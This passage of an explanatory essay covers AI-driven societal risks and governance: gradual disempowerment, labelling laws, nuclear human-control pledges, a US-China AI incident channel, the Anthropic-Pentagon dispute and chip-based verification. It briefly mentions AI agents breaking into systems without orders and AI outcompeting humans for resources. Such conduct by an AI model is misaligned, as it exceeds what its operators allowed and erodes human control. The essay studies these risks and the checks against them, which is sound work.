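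Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, and a shock then causes the whole system to collapse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without any collapse. Markets and governments serve people partly because people shop and vote, but also because these systems need human work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. As AI takes over their work, people would lose income and bargaining power.

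Competition drives the loss of human influence. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying for rules that suit them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich for a while as their influence disappears, or might eventually be unable to afford food and energy because AI systems outbid them.

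These two risks would have different warning signs. Before a collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, failures might become more frequent and recoveries slower, though she does not specify at what point a society becomes too weak to survive a shock. Gradual disempowerment could happen during an economic boom, so workers' share of income would be a better indicator than growth.

Even that share is an imperfect guide to political influence. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can protect citizens if they exist before the money arrives, which is another reason to start early.

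### Would people adapt?

Societies survived the arrival of print and broadcasting, and they may adapt to AI too. People learn to distrust new kinds of lies, and they organise against technologies that hurt them. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and resistance, which could slow or reverse the trend.

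Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could replace people at almost every kind of mental work, including writing, whereas print made writers more influential. Resistance would also be harder if the companies that gained from automation gained more influence over politics and culture. These are good reasons not to rely on precedent, but they don't show that resistance would fail.

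The precedents are only partly comforting. Printers helped spread a manual for hunting witches in the 1480s, and the first scientific journals did not appear until 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg's press. In 1994, decades after radio became common, a Rwandan station encouraged its listeners to murder their Tutsi neighbours. Societies did adapt, but slowly and with great harm along the way, and for most of that time nuclear weapons did not exist.

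Jedlička doesn't expect adaptation to be smooth either. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before such AI exists. An attack on a rival's AI programme would be an extreme example. Resistance may prevent a slow decline but still cause a crisis.

### Chains nobody can measure

A long chain of causes is less likely than it sounds, because each added step makes it less probable even though the extra detail often makes it more convincing. If a route from AI to catastrophe has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent per step, the chance falls to less than 2 per cent.

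There may be many routes to the same disaster, so showing that one is unlikely doesn't show that the total risk is small. But a researcher can keep inventing routes until the total looks alarming. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that an influential approach to existential risk relies on simple threat models and appears to assume that technology determines what society does. They also object to its use of expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If the imagined loss is large enough, it can outweigh everything else even when its probability is tiny and poorly supported.

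Studying the early steps avoids much of this problem. Researchers can measure how quickly officials correct a false rumour, how many people obey a genuine warning and how often warning systems fail. They can't observe existential catastrophes repeatedly to see which early failures lead to them. But reducing false alarms is worthwhile even if the rest of the proposed chain from those failures to catastrophe is wrong.

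### When the remedy does harm

Seger presents epistemic security as a present problem, with examples such as fraud and bank runs, and still argues for sustained work on it. People who use "long-term" only to mean late can fairly be criticized, because talk of the distant future can become an excuse for doing nothing now or draw attention away from people AI already harms.

An exaggerated concern for the future can also justify too much action. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating more and more things, including the spread of knowledge, as security threats. They fear that this leads to constant surveillance of the whole planet. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that proposed solutions will do more harm than good.

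This objection is especially serious for epistemic security. A government that gained the power to remove false information could use that power to hide its own mistakes. Measures that help people check a claim, such as signed recordings and independent newspapers, carry less of this risk than measures that let an official decide what is true.

Other risks may also deserve the money more. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a 2020 estimate that the Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. A small increase in that budget might do a great deal of good.

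Even if epistemic security helps with every crisis, as its supporters can argue, it isn't necessarily the best investment. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, of which pandemics account for 3 percentage points. A programme that reduced every risk by 2 per cent of its size would remove 0.2 points, while one that reduced only the pandemic risk by a tenth would remove 0.3. The choice depends on cost and effectiveness, and there is very little evidence about either for epistemic security. Some measures, such as testing a hotline, cost so little that they would take hardly any money from other work.

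### If a century of progress takes a decade

Rapid AI progress would bring distant dangers closer without making institutions much faster. Suppose a danger is 30 years of ordinary technical progress away and a remedy takes 12 years to build. A government could wait 18 years before starting. If progress doubled in speed, the danger would arrive in 15 years and the government could wait only three. If it tripled, the danger would arrive in 10 years, and a government that started today would finish two years too late.

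MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to the past in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

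Some delays come from legal requirements rather than the speed of human thought. In 2020, a US advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly in part because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. A government can shorten a notice period, but it can't make citizens trust a new institution ten times as quickly.

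Advanced AI might eventually help solve some of these problems, so it can make sense to leave them until then. Waiting won't work for a danger that arrives before the help does. Waiting may also leave it too late to reach agreements about sharing power, because a state has less reason to share once it knows it is winning.

How long a remedy takes and whether the damage could be undone are better guides to what governments should do first than the usual division between near-term and long-term policy. Officials can usually replace a bad label for AI images within a few years, so they have room to experiment. They have to think much earlier about a submarine fleet or the rules for launching nuclear weapons, even if nobody can say when the danger will come.

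## What have governments and AI companies done about them?

Governments have passed labelling laws and promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and AI companies have set limits on how people may use their models. Most of these measures are hard to check, and there is little evidence yet of their effects. Some labelling laws carry large fines, but the international nuclear promises are political commitments that no court could enforce.

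| Measure | Problem it addresses | Whom it binds | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU transparency duties | Fakes and undisclosed chatbots | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Regulators can test products |
| China's labelling rules | Fakes | AI services and platforms in China | Only the Chinese state can check fully |
| Company bans on influence operations | Fake crowds | The company's users | Mostly by trusting the company |
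| Pledges of human control | Automated or mistaken nuclear launch | Governments, politically | No agreed method |
| US-China incident channel | Accidents that look like attacks | Both governments, politically | The victim may discover an unreported incident |
| Company limits on military use | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Customers, by contract | Very hard on classified networks |

### Labels and account bans

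The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Suppliers of AI generators must put machine-readable marks in the output, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that year, postponed other parts of the Act but left most of these duties in place. It gave suppliers a few extra months to add the marks to output from generators already on the market.

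A regulator can check a generator fairly easily by making some files with it and looking for the marks. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a propagandist running an open-source model outside the EU has little to fear from these fines, and labels on honest companies' content may even help him. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the ones without warnings.

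China's rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark content as suspected AI if they find other signs that AI made it. This could catch some fakes whose makers left out the label. But a government that censors its critics could also use a "suspected AI" label to discredit genuine footage of a protest, and no independent body could overrule it.

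OpenAI and Anthropic ban covert influence operations, close the accounts they catch and publish some of the cases. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and judged that none had gained a meaningful audience by using its models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas and decide when they should comment on or like real people's posts. Outsiders can't tell how many operations the companies missed. Closing an account also does little if the operator can switch to an open-source model.

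### Britain and the free-speech objection

Seger's proposal to treat information as critical infrastructure would give the British government a responsibility it does not clearly have now. The government could name an official to coordinate public information in an emergency, hold exercises in responding to fast-moving rumours, and keep backup ways to reach people when phones or websites fail. None of this is a legal duty yet. An auditor could check whether the exercises took place, but their effect would be hard to measure before a real emergency.

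Britain's main law in this area, the Online Safety Act of 2023, mostly concerns illegal content, and most false statements are legal. A parliamentary committee concluded in July 2025 that the Act would have made little difference to the false stories that helped cause the 2024 riots, even if it had been fully in force. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers dropped a plan to regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults, partly because critics said it would restrict free speech.

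Those critics have a strong case, since whoever decides what is false can be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the origin of the virus was under official investigation. A year later, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, paused it after about three weeks and then closed it. Opponents had compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the department had explained the board's purpose so poorly that even sympathetic people found it hard to defend.

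Governments can release confirmed facts sooner, as officials could have done after the Southport attack, without silencing anyone. If a government asks platforms to remove content, it could publish each request and let a court review it. This would make mistakes easier to discover, though it would not prevent them.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan accepted similar wording in 2024 when it endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from an international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States reached a separate understanding that year.

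In October 2025 SIPRI found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not yet expressed a clear official position, so five of the nine nuclear-armed states had. Higher counts, of up to seven, rely on looser statements, such as the Russian missile commander's remark that replacing humans was "currently impractical".

When the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear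 weapons.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls this promise "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are very unlikely to hand such a decision to a computer anyway. Ford, who once led arms-control policy at the US State Department, adds that the promise might not hold once a full-scale nuclear war has begun. A state might then want to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as quickly as possible, and he sees some logic in letting AI do this without human approval. That would break the promise, but he doubts that keeping it would be a high priority by then.

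American law has taken a similar position since December 2024, when it became US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy carries no penalty and barely addresses the analysis a president sees before deciding. Congress can question officials about it, but foreign governments have no way to check compliance. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

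International texts have had mixed support. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly called on nuclear-armed states to affirm human control over command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution. At the next REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. No state is publicly known to have cancelled or changed a weapon because of any of these texts.

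### Why nobody has defined "human control"

Suppose software scans 10,000 satellite images, picks out 12 and labels them as showing preparations for a nuclear launch. A second program ranks four possible responses, and the president chooses one. A government could call this human control because the president made the decision. But if humans must control everything critical to "informing" the decision, people may also have to select and interpret the images.

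States disagree about which systems count as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). SIPRI reports that in China the term mainly means the software used for technical command systems, while the American definition ranges from monitoring and planning to managing forces. States also disagree about whether a human should approve each step (in the loop) or watch and be able to intervene (on the loop).

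Diplomats have argued about the same idea for conventional autonomous weapons since 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to keep significant control over the choice of targets and the attack itself. According to a UN summary of states' views, operators should be able to limit where and for how long a weapon operates, change its mission and switch it off. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Russia rejects international discussion of forms and degrees of human involvement. This work only partly applies to nuclear forces. An off switch is an important safeguard for a drone on patrol, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

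Vague promises are also politically useful because a state can sign one without revealing how its command system works or giving up an advantage it may want later. Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself because they fear it makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. SIPRI reports that the United States left the principle out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI because of these objections, as it was seeking other countries' support.

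SIPRI advises considering each command function separately. A definition that did this might, for example, let software flag a possible launch but require an officer to examine the original sensor readings before anyone alerts the president. Each state could then test its own procedures against these requirements, though its rivals would still have to trust its report of the result.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

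In May 2026 American and Chinese officials, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, discussed an emergency channel for AI. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set one up, along with a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" in both places but is otherwise nearly identical.

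The channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone ordering it to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several specialists on how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident that affected nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

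Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should also let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then announced a further understanding, this time about all military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

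These promises are very different, because under the second a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose the targets for weeks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

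Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change for a president who had resisted regulation, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and did not mention arms-reduction talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

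The diplomacy has therefore produced a commitment to keep talking. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still thinks talks could help each side understand the risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

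AI companies can also limit military use through their contracts, but the American government has punished one that tried. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The designation lets the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the decision the day before the United States attacked Iran with the help of Maven, which relied on Claude.

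He made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a California court ruled that the first was invalid and that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The judges accepted that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. They held that the law did not require the company to have hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought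 it did. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how to fight wars. But the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without restricting its contractors. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, warned the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to such a designation.

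Other companies have loosened their rules. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in the same week as Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, so part of the dispute with Anthropic seems to have been about who decides whether a use breaks those limits.

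A company can do little to enforce such limits once its model is on a classified network, where it may not be able to see what people ask it. It could train the model to refuse, but the appeals court treated refusals as evidence of risk. There is no public evidence that contractual limits have prevented a particular strike or surveillance programme.

### What could work without trust?

A measure can work between rivals who distrust each other if cheating is likely to be detected, or if each side gains from complying regardless of what the other does. Few leaders want to give up the power to launch nuclear weapons, so a promise not to hand it to AI meets the second condition but changes little.

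Incident notification could also work without trust, provided that governments hear about most accidents. Suppose a country finds a foreign AI agent in its network and thinks the intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. The other government would report only 5 per cent of deliberate intrusions, because a report would reveal the operation.

| Share of accidents that the other side reports | Chance of a deliberate intrusion after a report | Chance of a deliberate intrusion if no report comes |
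|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 51% |
| 80% | 6% | 83% |

If governments report most accidents to each other, a report is very reassuring. But failing to report one then becomes alarming, so an accident that a company doesn't notice could look worse than it would have without a channel. This is why Triolo's point about domestic reporting matters. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days would be far too slow in a military crisis, and the reports go to the state government rather than to the officials who would have to call Beijing.

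Another proposal is for states to promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Ford considers attacks on these systems during a conventional war more dangerous than AI inside nuclear command. Software that looks for the fastest way to win might target a headquarters that also controls nuclear weapons, and the victim might think a nuclear attack had begun.

A ban on cyberattacks alone would be hard to enforce, because spying and sabotage can look alike. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, because any identified intruder would have broken it. But states also enter these networks to learn whether an attack is coming, and may not want to stop. An agreement among nuclear-armed states also wouldn't bind everyone who can do such damage. SIPRI notes that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has damaged Russian early-warning radars with AI-guided drones.

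Each state can still reduce this danger alone. It could program its targeting software to exclude known nuclear command sites unless a senior commander approves an exception, and it could move its own nuclear communications off networks that ordinary forces use. A state that takes the first step gives up some military advantage, but it also protects itself from provoking a nuclear response by mistake.

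Hardware-based verification is meant to expose cheating by having AI chips record what they do. In a version that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, chips occasionally store a short code computed from the current state of the model they are training. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors repeat small parts of the training to check whether the codes match. If a secret project used a tenth of a country's declared chips, inspectors who examined 29 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the project had used.

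Chips could also help verify their location. A trusted server would send a coded message that only a particular chip could respond to correctly, and time the response. If the response arrived within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

These methods would require chips that resist tampering by the governments that own them, and no agreement between states uses such a system yet. Inspectors would also need a reliable count of every country's chips. That is getting harder because, according to Bessent, China is ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it develops its own. Hardware checks are best suited to very large training projects, such as an attempt to build superintelligence. A finished model that advises a nuclear commander might run on a single server, and the chip's records would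 not show whether the commander had looked at the evidence before taking the model's advice.
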